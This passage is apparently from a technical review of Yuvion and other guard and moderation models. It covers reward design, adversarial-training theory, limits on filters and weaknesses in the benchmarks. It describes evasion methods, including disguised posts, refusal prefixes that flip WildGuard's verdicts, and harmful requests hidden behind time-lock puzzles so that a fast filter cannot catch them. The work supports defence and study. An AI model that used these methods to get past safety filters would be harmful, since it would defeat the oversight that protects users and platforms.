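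Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose all four answers are correct but the judge marks one down slightly, giving rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The advantages are again +0.58 three times and −1.73 once, as if the fourth answer had let a harmful post through. Noise in the judge's scores can therefore produce full-strength updates. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, would give advantages of +0.005 and −0.015.

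It is impossible to tell how exposed Yuvion is to these problems without the weights. Its developers also did not compare the model with and without this round of GRPO, so they provide no measure of how much the round helped against evasion.

### Rewards that encourage over-flagging

A more ordinary way for a reward to produce wrong verdicts is to penalize one kind of error much more than the other. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, wrongly flagging a harmless post earns 0, and missing a harmful post loses 3. If the probability that a post is harmful is q, flagging it earns q points on average, and passing it earns (1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q. Flagging scores higher whenever q is above 0.2, so the model learns to flag some posts that are more likely harmless than harmful.

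The reward in *MedGuardBench* gives its largest penalty for missed unsafe cases. GRPO with this reward had the highest unsafe recall of the methods tested, but a different method had the most accurate verdicts overall. Accepting lower overall accuracy for higher recall may be sensible when a miss could mean a dangerous combination of medicines. On a social network where nearly all posts are harmless, it could lead to a very large number of wrong flags.

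The choice of training inputs can also cause over-flagging, even if the reward treats both errors equally. If the only inputs to GRPO were successful evasions, all correctly labeled as harmful, a model could earn the full reward by flagging everything. Developers therefore need to include harmless posts that are similarly hard to judge. Yuvion's developers collect posts that the model wrongly flags in use, but they do not say how many they use for reinforcement learning. The model wrongly flagged only 0.18% of requests in two sets of harmless instructions, which is evidence against general over-flagging but does not show how the model treats harmless slang or odd spelling.

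### Reading the safety policy at run time

A model that has learned one set of rules may need retraining when the rules change. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from Alibaba, also built on Qwen3, that can take new rules as part of its input. *Yuvion LLM* presents this guard model as a product of the same training method.

The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, receives the names of 28 built-in categories of harm, any extra rules from the operator, and the text to judge. The model learned what the built-in categories mean in training, so the prompt does not define them. An operator can add, widen or narrow categories. For example, a shop could ban hunting equipment, or a platform could decide that only open praise of terrorist leaders counts as terrorist content.

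The model's first output token is a code for "safe" or for one of the categories, and an explanation follows if the operator wants one. The model gives a probability for the category it chooses, and the operator can set a different threshold for each category. A chatbot company could act on the first token alone and generate explanations only for audits.

Putting the verdict first also makes the probability more useful. Liu and colleagues found that when a model reasons first, the reasoning usually reveals the conclusion, so the probability of the final label is close to 0 or 1. Changing the threshold then has little effect, and they had to average over several rounds of reasoning to get usable scores. YuFeng-XGuard avoids this problem, but it writes its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation cannot improve the verdict and may not reflect what led to it.

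To teach the model to follow changing rules, the developers take a text with a known label and have a larger model write new rules for it. Some of these rules reverse the label, for instance by banning an otherwise harmless topic. Others leave it unchanged, for instance by widening a category without covering this text. The larger model then labels the text under the new rules without seeing its earlier answer. Another model checks the result, and the developers discard examples on which the two models disagree.

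As a result, the same text can be safe in one training example and unsafe in another, so the model has to use the rules to label both correctly. Disguising harmless text along with harmful text applies the same principle.

The developers tested the model on new shopping rules and on changes to existing categories. The table shows the results alongside those of untrained Qwen3 models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

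| Model | New rules: recall | New rules: F1 | Changed categories: precision | Changed categories: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Training gave the 8-billion-parameter model roughly the performance it would otherwise need step-by-step reasoning to reach, at a much lower running cost. Changed categories were harder for models to handle than new rules. On the changed-category test, about a third of YuFeng-XGuard's flags were wrong. Its F1 score of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks because, as on the RedNote posts, flagging everything would score about 0.67. That estimate assumes about half of the items broke the rules, as another model's recall of 0.95 and precision of 0.50 suggest.

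One likely reason is that a changed category competes with what the model has already learned about it. *LPG* (2026) warns that models reasoning freely tend to skim the rules they receive and fall back on earlier safety training. The guard model in that paper must first work out what the user is really asking for, then pick out the relevant rules, and finally give a verdict with the numbers of any broken rules. Identifying the intent first is meant to help especially with disguised requests, since a request hidden in a role-play may not resemble anything in the rules until the model has worked out its purpose.

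Other developers restrict what counts as a valid answer. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a text-and-image model that can name only categories active in the current policy. *RePolicy* adds irrelevant and made-up policies to the list from which its model chooses, so the model has to match the policy to the situation. *AdaGuard* describes a guard model that takes user-defined rules and has to list the broken ones in order. Its training reward treats the right rules in the wrong order differently from the wrong rules, but its final test counts both as failures.

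### Whether the guard model used the same method

YuFeng-XGuard outperformed Yuvion and every other dedicated guard model in the *Yuvion LLM* comparison, and Yuvion's developers take this as evidence for their training method. But the two accounts of YuFeng-XGuard's training do not match. According to *YuFeng-XGuard*, the final model relies only on supervised fine-tuning. If the released model is the one described there, its success is evidence for the training data and the fine-tuning, but not for GRPO or for feeding successful evasions back into training.

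YuFeng-XGuard's developers tried GRPO on a version trained with 2 million examples. The reward gave 0.5 points for a correct safe-or-unsafe verdict and 0.5 for the correct category, and subtracted 0.2 for a badly formatted answer. Before GRPO, the model did worse on all eight groups of tests when it explained first and then gave its verdict. GRPO improved the explanation-first results on all eight. On attack prompts, the F1 score rose from 92.47% to 94.09%. When the verdict came first, as it does in the released model, the F1 score on attack prompts rose only from 93.66% to 93.79%. The developers decided that GRPO was not worth the added complexity.

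The experiment is a weak test of Yuvion's approach because it reused the SFT data instead of new evasions. After SFT, the model probably answered many of those inputs correctly every time, and such inputs would have taught it nothing about the verdict.

The developers also give two examples of how GRPO changed the model's explanations. One concerns a question about household items that people mistake for drug-making tools. Before GRPO, the explanation described the question as a neutral request for information, but afterwards it stressed the link with illegal drug production. The developers regard this as greater awareness of risk, but it could equally be a step towards flagging innocent questions. Their tests show no general move in that direction, since scores also rose slightly on prompts that test whether the model allows acceptable content.

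Run-time rules let operators respond quickly to some evasions. If moderators discover that an ordinary word has become code for a drug, they can add that meaning to the rules the same day. But rules mostly define what is forbidden, and a model cannot apply them to a disguised message it doesn't understand. YuFeng-XGuard's developers list new and adaptive attacks missing from the training data among the model's remaining weaknesses.

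## What theory says about robustness to new evasions

Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form that shows which evasions it can protect a model against. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for image classifiers as two problems, one inside the other. Adapted to text, it is

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ],

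where x is a text, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and S(x) the set of rewrites an attacker may use. The inner problem is to find the rewrite on which the model does worst. The outer problem is to choose parameters that make this worst loss as small as possible, averaged over all texts. If the developer gets the result close to zero, hardly any text has a rewrite in S(x) that fools the model. The guarantee does not extend to rewrites outside S(x).

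### Which rewrites to allow

For images, S(x) can simply limit each pixel's change to a fixed amount. Mądry and colleagues set this limit at 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for a set of small photographs. A program can instantly check whether an altered picture obeys the limit, but robustness was still hard to achieve. Their classifier was right on 87.3% of unaltered photographs but only 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried.

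For moderation, S(x) should contain all texts with the same meaning as x, but no formula identifies them. Counting changed letters does not work, because adding "not" changes only three letters but reverses the meaning, while a coded version may keep the meaning and share no words with the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes asking people to rate from 1 to 5 how well a rewrite preserves the meaning, and accepting the rewrite if its average rating reaches a chosen threshold. People can rate a few hundred rewrites this way, but not the millions that training might need.

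The answer also depends on who the raters are. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that the audience may be on the attacker's side. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with a badly cropped picture, and gamblers with a strangely worded advert. S(x) therefore includes rewrites that look nothing like the original, and some that only insiders understand.

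### Training against an imperfect attacker

Since developers cannot search all of S(x), they train on the rewrites that some attack generator A finds. Each of these is only one member of the set, so

L(θ, A(x), y) ≤ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y).

A low training loss can mean that the model is robust or that the generator is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers against a weak generator that took a single large step, the classifiers learned to recognise its narrow range of outputs and had no resistance to an attack that took many small steps. They had more reason to trust the many-step attack, because it reached similar losses, with no outliers, from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. Similar losses would be less reassuring for text, because a search through odd spellings could reach the same loss every time without ever trying slang.

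Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied what a developer can guarantee without being able to specify S(x), the set of possible rewrites of x. They obtained guarantees for the whole set by assuming a perfect attacker, which either finds a rewrite that fools the model or correctly reports that none exists. With an imperfect attacker, the guarantee covers only future attacks by that same attacker, and only if the attacker does not adapt.

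They also studied a developer who updates the model after every successful attack. If some setting of the parameters would resist every allowed rewrite, the number of attacks that can ever succeed is limited. The limit depends on how many different rules the model could learn. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, it could be as high as 128 billion successful attacks, which is too many for the limit to be useful in practice. The limit also applies only if the developer finds out about each successful attack.

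Training against one kind of attack can make a model weaker against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a simple task with one strong clue and many weak ones. A model that relies on the strong clue fails against an attacker who can completely change one clue, and a model that relies on the weak clues fails against an attacker who can slightly change every clue. Averaged over the two attacks, no model does better than guessing. In their experiments with real images, a model trained against several attacks usually had an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained separately for each attack. Language has many more clues than the simple task, so the trade-off is not necessarily as severe for moderation models.

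### Reading intent or spotting fingerprints

Robustness could transfer to unseen attacks because a gambling advert's offer stays the same however it is disguised. If a model identifies the offer before applying the safety policy, the developer does not need a list of disguises. This is plausible because readers must be able to work out the meaning from the text and what they already know. Adversarial training might only have to teach a large language model to use its existing knowledge of spelling, slang and foreign languages when it moderates.

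However, a model can often fit the training data without learning to decode evasions. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure fixed in advance produces a particular distribution of inputs, which the defender can learn to detect. For example, a language model that rewrites adverts may overuse certain symbols, phrases and sentence lengths. A moderation model can flag these patterns without decoding anything, and will then fail when someone else does the rewriting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of problem "shortcut learning". An attacker that responds to the current model is harder to detect this way, which is one reason to generate new attacks throughout training.

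Suppose a developer trains a model on plain text and two disguises: symbols in place of letters, and sound-alike words. After release, someone uses a third disguise, mixed languages. The model might have learned any of these rules:

- **Intent:** work out the meaning, however it is written, and flag betting.
- **Fingerprint:** flag plain betting words, and flag anything with swapped symbols or sound-alike words.
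- **Two decoders:** undo swapped symbols and sound-alike words, then flag betting words.

| Text | In training? | Correct answer | Intent | Fingerprint | Two decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain betting advert | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Plain invitation to a board game | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Betting advert with symbols | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Betting advert with sound-alikes | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
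| Board game invitation with symbols | No | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Betting advert in mixed languages | No | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |

All three rules fit the training data perfectly, so neither the SFT loss nor a reward for correct verdicts favours one over another. If the developer also disguises harmless text, as in *DARWIN*, the fingerprint rule no longer fits. The two-decoder rule still does, and adding more examples of the same two disguises would not change that. Which rule the model learns then depends on its earlier training and on which rule is easier to learn.

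*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a training method designed to find features that have the same relationship with the label in every "environment". In moderation, the environments could be types of disguise. Intent would then be a stable feature, while the traces each disguise leaves in the text would be varying features. The paper proves that, with linear models and unlimited data from each environment, the method succeeds if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise the model relies partly on the varying features. A model that uses only varying features can even have a lower training error than the best model that uses only stable ones.

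The method would therefore fail with two disguises and 20 independent fingerprints, however many examples of each disguise the developer collected. Adding new types of disguise would help more than adding examples of old ones. The theorem does not cover pretrained language models, which may already have a strong tendency to rely on the meaning of text.

Guard models sometimes learn fingerprints, as Feng, Zang and colleagues found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026). They examined WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the guard model WildGuard. Of its 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "harmless". Developers often get their harmless examples from well-behaved chatbots, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and their harmful examples from chatbots without safety training. A guard model can therefore learn to label replies that contain refusals as harmless,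 regardless of what else they contain.

To test this, the researchers added each of three short refusals to the start of 282 harmful replies and left the rest of each reply unchanged. WildGuard had flagged 67% of the original replies. At least one of the refusals changed its verdict to "harmless" on 38% of the 282, more than half of those it had flagged. Three control sentences that did not refuse anything changed the verdict on only 0.7%. Two guard models trained on more varied harmless replies changed their verdicts on 5.6% and 4.9%, little more than with the control sentences. These models also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison suggests but does not prove that varied data help.

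Feng and colleagues also partly removed the shortcut without retraining, by suppressing a small set of internal components associated with it in seven guard models. The average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. They had chosen the components using refusals at the start of replies, but suppressing them also helped when the refusal came in the middle or at the end, so the effect transferred to new positions, though only for a familiar cue.

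### Limits on judging meaning

Other limits apply however a developer trains the model. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So if a safety policy forbids code that behaves in a certain way, no filter can judge every piece of code correctly. As the researchers acknowledge, the theorem assumes unlimited memory and text of any length.

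Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a chatbot can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. If the length of texts is limited, there are finitely many forbidden texts, so a perfect filter exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it.

Their results also set no minimum on a filter's average error, but a low average can hide a serious weakness. If attackers send 1,000 of a million messages and half of theirs get through, the filter misses 500 attacks, yet its error rate is only 0.05% if it makes no other mistakes.

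Another result from Glukhov and colleagues does not assume texts of unlimited length. It assumes that a chatbot can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user can decode the result, and that the filter receives only the chatbot's output, not the code. Any innocent-looking output could then be a forbidden text in code. If the policy forbids any text at all, a filter that has to block forbidden texts in every such code must therefore block every output. The result does not apply to a filter that also receives the user's instructions, but such a filter may have to work out what a complicated set of instructions would do.

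### Limits on fast filters

A filter might be possible in principle but too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some chatbots have harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. One such puzzle is to calculate

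r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p·q,

with p and q both large primes. Someone who knows p and q can use a shortcut to get the answer quickly. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number t times in sequence, and extra computers do not help.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request behind a time-lock puzzle, inside a prompt that reads like an ordinary one. The chatbot has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter does not. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that the filter runs much faster than the chatbot, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in. It also assumes that the chatbot looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues admit that this last assumption is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.

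Their theorem about checking a chatbot's outputs covers even filters that run longer than the chatbot, within limits. However, it concerns outputs whose harm is very hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They note that building a filter is trivial when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful.

### What the limits leave possible

These proofs rely on hidden meanings that take a secret code or a great deal of computation to recover, but an ordinary gambling advert has to make sense to people who have neither. A developer can therefore aim for robustness on a smaller set S(x), containing only rewrites that ordinary readers understand unaided. Jian and colleagues similarly require a rewrite's harm to remain recognisable. People can recover the meaning of these rewrites quickly, so none of the theorems rules out a model that does so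 equally well, though experiments are needed to show whether adversarial training produces one.

Private codes are harder to detect, even if they consist of ordinary words. Suppose that for every person who uses a phrase to sell drugs, 50 use it innocently. A model that sees only the phrase must either miss the seller or wrongly flag the other 50, no matter how well it understands language. It needs more evidence, such as the account's history, earlier messages or reports from users.

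Readability gives a guard model less protection because only the chatbot has to decode the prompt. Checking the chatbot's reply as well can help, since the harmful answer may be in plain language even when the request was not. A developer can also give the guard model more time to reason about suspicious prompts, which narrows the computation gap that Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts requires.

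Robustness also depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. If each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker succeeds 64% of the time with 20 attempts but only 14% of the time with three. Restricting repeated attempts can therefore make a moderation system more robust without changing the model.

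## What a developer's own benchmarks show

Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model has learned to read disguised meanings. Yuvion's developers tested their model on RiskEval, a collection of 93 benchmarks that they assembled themselves. It has four levels: general knowledge and reasoning, public safety tests, the developers' own test of plain and disguised posts, and tasks from Alibaba's moderation work. They compared the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Yuvion with the Qwen3 models they started from.

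### Results on disguised text

The test of disguised posts is the most relevant to evasion. The developers started with real posts that users had already disguised, and an automated attacker rewrote them further. The table gives the combined score (bypass rate times meaning score) as a percentage, where lower is better.

| Model | Overall | Pornography | Advertising | Gambling and fraud | Abuse | Spam |
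|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 42.7 | 16.5 | 54.8 | 25.6 | 32.6 |
| Yuvion-8B | 28.1 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 48.3 | 21.3 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.7 | 35.3 | 15.5 | 40.9 | 17.5 | 29.3 |
| Yuvion-32B | 20.6 | 16.8 | 6.7 | 33.7 | 16.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 24.4 | 31.4 | 9.9 | 35.2 | 17.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3 | 29.6 | 7.0 | 38.5 | 10.7 | 24.5 |

Yuvion's training lowered the overall score by 6.3 points for the small model and 7.1 for the large one. Moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, without special training, lowered it by 6.7. The training therefore helped about as much as quadrupling the model's size.

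Just over half of the large model's gain came from the pornography category, and another quarter came from advertising. The model improved by 7.2 points on gambling and fraud, but that remained the easiest category for the attacker. Its score on abuse hardly changed, and its score on spam rose by only 0.2 points. The small model's gain was spread more evenly, and its largest improvement was on spam. The developers do not explain the difference.

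Yuvion-32B leads GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, by only 1.7 points, and that lead depends on the pornography category. Averaged over the other four categories, GPT-5.4 scores 20.2 and Yuvion-32B scores 21.6. The developers also don't say how many rewrites they tested each model on. With 1,000 each, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 1.8 points, so chance could easily account for the lead. The 7.1-point gain over Qwen3-32B would be almost four times that standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so the ranking may be out of date.

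The developers publish only the product of the bypass rate and the meaning score, but an operator would want to know each one. Yuvion-32B's 33.7% on gambling and fraud could mean that 42% of rewrites got through with an average meaning score of 0.8, or that 56% got through with an average of 0.6.

### Plain text, with and without spam

The developers built a second test from the same five categories, using harmful text in standard wording. The table shows macro F1 in per cent (higher is better) next to the change in the combined score on disguised text.

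| Category | Plain text: Qwen3-32B | Plain text: Yuvion-32B | Disguised text: change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 84.0 | 93.8 | −8.8 |
| Pornography | 83.6 | 92.3 | −18.5 |
| Abuse | 83.8 | 95.3 | −0.8 |
| Spam | 75.7 | 57.2 | −0.2 |
| Gambling and fraud | 84.9 | 95.7 | −7.2 |
| Average | 82.4 | 86.8 | −7.1 |

The developers' headline score for Yuvion-32B, 94.2, excludes spam. They argue that spam is hard to distinguish from harmless repetitive posts, which makes the labels doubtful. Scores on spam did vary widely, from 41.9 to 75.7 across the models they tested. But doubtful labels would lower Qwen3's scores too, and they don't explain why training reduced the spam scores of both model sizes by almost the same amount. The large model fell by 18.5 points and the small one by 19.0, from 60.9 to 41.9. Yuvion may have learned to distinguish spam from harmless chatter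 differently from the people who labelled the test.

Leaving out spam also changes the ranking. Yuvion-8B averages 82.8 with spam included, behind GPT-5.4 (85.2), Qwen3-Max (85.3) and DeepSeek-R1 (85.6). Its average rises to 93.1 when spam is excluded, ahead of every general-purpose model in the comparison.

Yuvion-8B scored worst of all models on plain spam and best on disguised spam. Flagging too many posts could explain both results, because wrongly flagging harmless posts lowers macro F1 but cannot lower the combined score. This is a guess, since the developers do not report precision and recall for spam.

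Progress on plain text can carry over very little to disguised text. Yuvion-32B gained 11.5 points on plainly worded abuse but almost nothing on disguised abuse. Gambling and fraud is its best category in plain text but its worst in disguised text.

A better score on disguised text does not necessarily mean that disguise has become less effective. Suppose one model catches 80 of 100 harmful posts in plain wording and 60 after rewriting, while another catches 95 and 70. The second model is safer because it misses 30 rewrites instead of 40, but disguise reduces its catches by 25, compared with 20 for the first. Some of Yuvion's gain on disguised text may similarly come from being better at identifying forbidden adverts, however they are worded. To separate the two effects, the developers would have to report how many posts Yuvion catches in plain wording but misses when disguised.

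### Public tests and general ability

On eight public datasets of harmful content, training raised the large model's average macro F1 from 69.1 to 78.2. ToxiGen is the most relevant to evasion because its machine-written hate speech is mostly implicit. Yuvion-32B scored 86.0 on it, compared with 73.3 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.4 remained ahead of Yuvion-32B on COLD, a Chinese dataset of offensive language, by 74.8 to 72.6. The small model's average rose only from 69.9 to 73.3, with clear gains on four datasets and slight losses on the other four. All eight datasets are fixed, so none tests what happens when an attacker responds to the model's decisions.

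The developers also ran Yuvion as a guard model, using the tests from *YuFeng-XGuard*. The large model's average F1 rose from 70.6 to 78.9 overall, and from 77.6 to 84.7 on attempts to manipulate a chatbot. The small model's average rose from 17.6 to 75.1, but that gain reflects its low starting point as much as the training. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, probably flagged very little, since it had a very low F1 and a false positive rate of only 0.35%.

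Switching on step-by-step reasoning might have fixed much of that. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that Qwen3-8B, when given changed safety rules, caught 4% of violations without reasoning and 96% with it, although about half of its flags were wrong either way. The description of Yuvion's test settings does not mention whether the Qwen3 models could reason before answering. If they could not, some of the gap is due to the lack of reasoning.

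Yuvion-32B lost little general ability through specialisation. Its average accuracy over 33 general tests was 0.799, compared with 0.810 for Qwen3-32B. But some of the larger losses were on Chinese tests. Accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.822 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and from 0.888 to 0.856 on a test of choosing the right idiom. A model needs this kind of knowledge to decode slang that was not in its training data, so these losses may matter more for unseen attacks than the small change in the average suggests.

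### False positives on ordinary requests

Yuvion-32B has a false positive rate of 0.18%, compared with 2.91% for Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from Alpaca and Belle, two collections of ordinary instructions to chatbots, such as requests to summarise or explain something. A model could do well on them and still wrongly flag harmless social network posts, such as jokes with misspelled words.

The guard tests include harmless prompts that look harmful, from the datasets XSTest and OverRefusal, but Yuvion's developers report only averages over larger groups of datasets. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives separate results for other guard models, which suggest that the averages can hide a serious problem. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 90.8 on XSTest in strict mode but only 10.0 on OverRefusal. In loose mode, which flags less, its OverRefusal score rose to 21.5, as expected if most of its errors were harmless prompts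 flagged as harmful. Even the best model scored only 41.9 on OverRefusal.

Those datasets still consist of requests to chatbots, whereas Yuvion mainly moderates posts. The benchmarks lack a set of harmless posts with the same slang, symbols and sound-alike words as the harmful ones. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the improvement on disguised text came from flagging such language more often, even when ordinary users meant no harm.

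### Why guard models scored zero

The in-house level consists of 11 tests of moderation skills and five business tasks. Yuvion-32B averaged 85.8 on the skill tests and 86.3 on the business tasks. Two guard models, Qwen3Guard-8B and Meta's Llama Guard 4, scored 0.00 on every skill test and no more than 0.03 on any business task. Yuvion's developers conclude that guard models lack the knowledge and detailed understanding of policy that real moderation requires.

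A score of zero is too low for that explanation. One of the tests is multiple choice, and if it has four options, random guessing should get about a quarter right. The scoring program, however, looks for a particular form of answer, such as an option letter, a list of names or a label from the task's own list. It can't read an answer from a guard model that replies "unsafe" and adds one of its own categories. Some of the tasks also have little to do with harm, such as identifying the emotion in a text or picking out the names of politicians.

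On tasks that fit its format, Qwen3Guard-8B does about as well as Yuvion-32B. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard-8B had an average F1 of 77.7 to 78.1 on prompts and 82.6 to 83.6 on chatbot replies, depending on the mode, while Yuvion-32B scored 77.6 and 82.3 under the same protocol. A fairer in-house comparison would convert the guard models' verdicts into the required labels wherever a safe-or-unsafe answer is enough, as it might be for insults or pornography. The developers have a practical point, because a company that needs names extracted from documents cannot use a guard model. But the zeros don't measure how well guard models recognise harm, whether or not it is disguised.

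*Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the team's report on a sister model for images and text, has similarly odd results. The general-purpose model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.0 on recognising sensitive people and 5.5 on a safety knowledge test with images, but 70.0 on the text version of that test. The developers blame gaps in Kimi's knowledge of Chinese safety matters. Refusals or answers in the wrong form could also produce such low scores, and the developers left Claude Opus 4.6 out of the table because of "guardrail issues".

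Familiarity with Alibaba's rules probably explains part of Yuvion's advantage over general-purpose models too. On the in-house test of moderating users' posts, Qwen3-32B scored 32.3 and Yuvion-32B scored 97.2, although Qwen3-32B averaged 82.4 on plain harmful text. Yuvion scored lower than Qwen3, however, on an in-house business test of detecting pornography. The large Yuvion model scored 74.3 against 74.8 for its Qwen3 counterpart, and the small one scored 69.4 against 78.5. This is hard to reconcile with the halved combined score on disguised pornography. Both results would make sense if Yuvion had simply become quicker to flag anything sexual, but the developers do not publish the figures that could confirm this.

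### What the ablations leave out

In an ablation, developers remove one part of the training to see what it contributed. The Yuvion paper and its appendices report only two, one removing text about harms and rules and the other removing training with tools. Neither removes the disguised examples or the round of GRPO on moderation tasks, and neither measures evasion.

Adding text about harms and rules raised the average score by 4.0 points, but about half of that gain came from one of the 12 tests, on recognising insults, where the score rose from 70.6 to 94.8. The original Qwen3 models had already scored above 90 on insults, so the rest of the training apparently damaged this skill, and the added text prevented the damage. The average gain over the other 11 tests was 2.1 points. The developers ran this comparison on early versions of Yuvion with less fine-tuning data, so the effect on the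 final model could differ.

As a result, the 7.1-point gain on disguised text can only be attributed to training as a whole. Most of it might come from disguised examples in SFT, from GRPO on successful evasions, or from better knowledge of what the rules forbid. Finding out would require testing at least two more versions of Yuvion on the same rewrites, one trained without any disguised text and one trained without GRPO.

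*Yuvion VL* isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, though for a different model and without a separate result for evasion. Adding it after supervised fine-tuning raised the average score on safety tests from 84.2 to 85.6. In another experiment, the developers ran reinforcement learning on public guard-model data and tested the result on three datasets from other sources. Scores rose from 77.9 to 82.1, from 48.7 to 59.5 and from 48.2 to 67.1, while the average on in-house safety tests barely changed (72.8 before, 72.6 after). This is some evidence that the gains from reinforcement learning can carry over to new collections of harmful content, though those collections may contain only familiar disguises or none at all.

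The same report gives practical evidence for training on inputs that the model sometimes gets right. The developers sampled five answers to each input and kept the inputs whose answers varied most in reward. Training on this 6% of the data, ordered from easy to hard, gave 63.5% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for all of the data.

### How new the test attacks were

Yuvion's training rewrites come from an attacker model, an automated search and live traffic. Its test rewrites come from what the developers call an automated red-teaming pipeline, where "red-teaming" means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. They don't name the model behind either one or say that they kept the two separate. The developers list word substitution and paraphrasing for both training and testing. The training text also contains sound-alike words, one of the disguises in the posts used to build the test.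 The test therefore contains new examples of types of evasion already covered in training, and the same model may have written rewrites for both. If so, Yuvion could have improved by learning patterns in that model's rewrites.

Test results may also influence the training. The developers check each updated version of Yuvion on RiskEval before releasing it, and choosing versions by their benchmark scores tends to raise those scores even if no test item enters the training data. *Yuvion VL* reports that the team looks for failures in its evaluation results and generates new training images from them. The text model's developers say they collect failures from live use and from attacks on the current version, but they don't say whether failures on RiskEval also go into the training data.

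It is also unclear how hard the test was. The developers do not say whether the attacker saw each model's decisions and revised its rewrites. They tested only six models because of the computing required, which suggests that they ran the attack separately on each one, but each run could still have been a single round of rewriting. The choice of attacking model can also greatly affect the success rate. In a later benchmark from the same team, which uses the same five categories but does not test Yuvion, Jian and colleagues changed only the attacking model and got success rates between 12% and 73% against one moderation model. Readers can therefore compare Yuvion-32B's 20.6% with the results for the other five models in the table, but not with results from other papers.

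The developers illustrate Yuvion's robustness with six examples: three increasingly disguised versions each of a drug-related message and a gambling-related one. Yuvion caught all six, while a general-purpose model missed the most heavily disguised version of each. Yuvion's explanations also gave the hidden meaning, as one would hope from a model that decodes disguises. But the developers chose the examples, and they could find a few successes even with a model that fails on a large share of disguised gambling posts.

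*Yuvion VL* reports more modest results for the sister model on EVADE-Bench, a public benchmark of evasive content from online shops. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 53.1 without step-by-step reasoning and 58.9 with it, while the corresponding Qwen3 models scored 47.4 and 45.2. The best general-purpose model scored only 53.4. The training helped, but the sister model's scores are still far below the 90s that Yuvion reaches on plain text in four of the team's own categories.

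Yuvion's developers warn that new evasion patterns outside the training data "may still pose challenges", and that they have tested the model mainly in Chinese and English. Their experiments do not measure how much either limitation affects the model, because they did not exclude any type of evasion or any language from training and then test the model on it.

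## Experiments on reasoning and reinforcement learning

A developer can test whether reinforcement learning adds anything to SFT by training one version of a model with SFT alone and another with both, using the same examples, then comparing them on a type of evasion absent from those examples. Yuvion's developers did not run this comparison, but researchers have run parts of it on guard models. Many of them also expect written reasoning to help. A model that first writes out the request in a text might be better able to decode an unfamiliar disguise than one that outputs a label directly. But the model might instead choose a label first and then generate reasons that fit it.

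### Learning from rewards alone

In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model, also called RSafe, using reinforcement learning without SFT beforehand. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. The prompt lists 18 categories of harm and includes instructions to reason step by step about whether the text falls under any of them, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". An operator can replace the list without retraining the model.

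During training with GRPO, the model writes four answers to each text, and a program gives each answer the reward

α·f + (1 − α)·c,

where f is 1 if the answer has the required format, c is 1 if the verdict is also correct, and α sets the balance between them. The reward does not depend on what the reasoning says, only on whether it is there.

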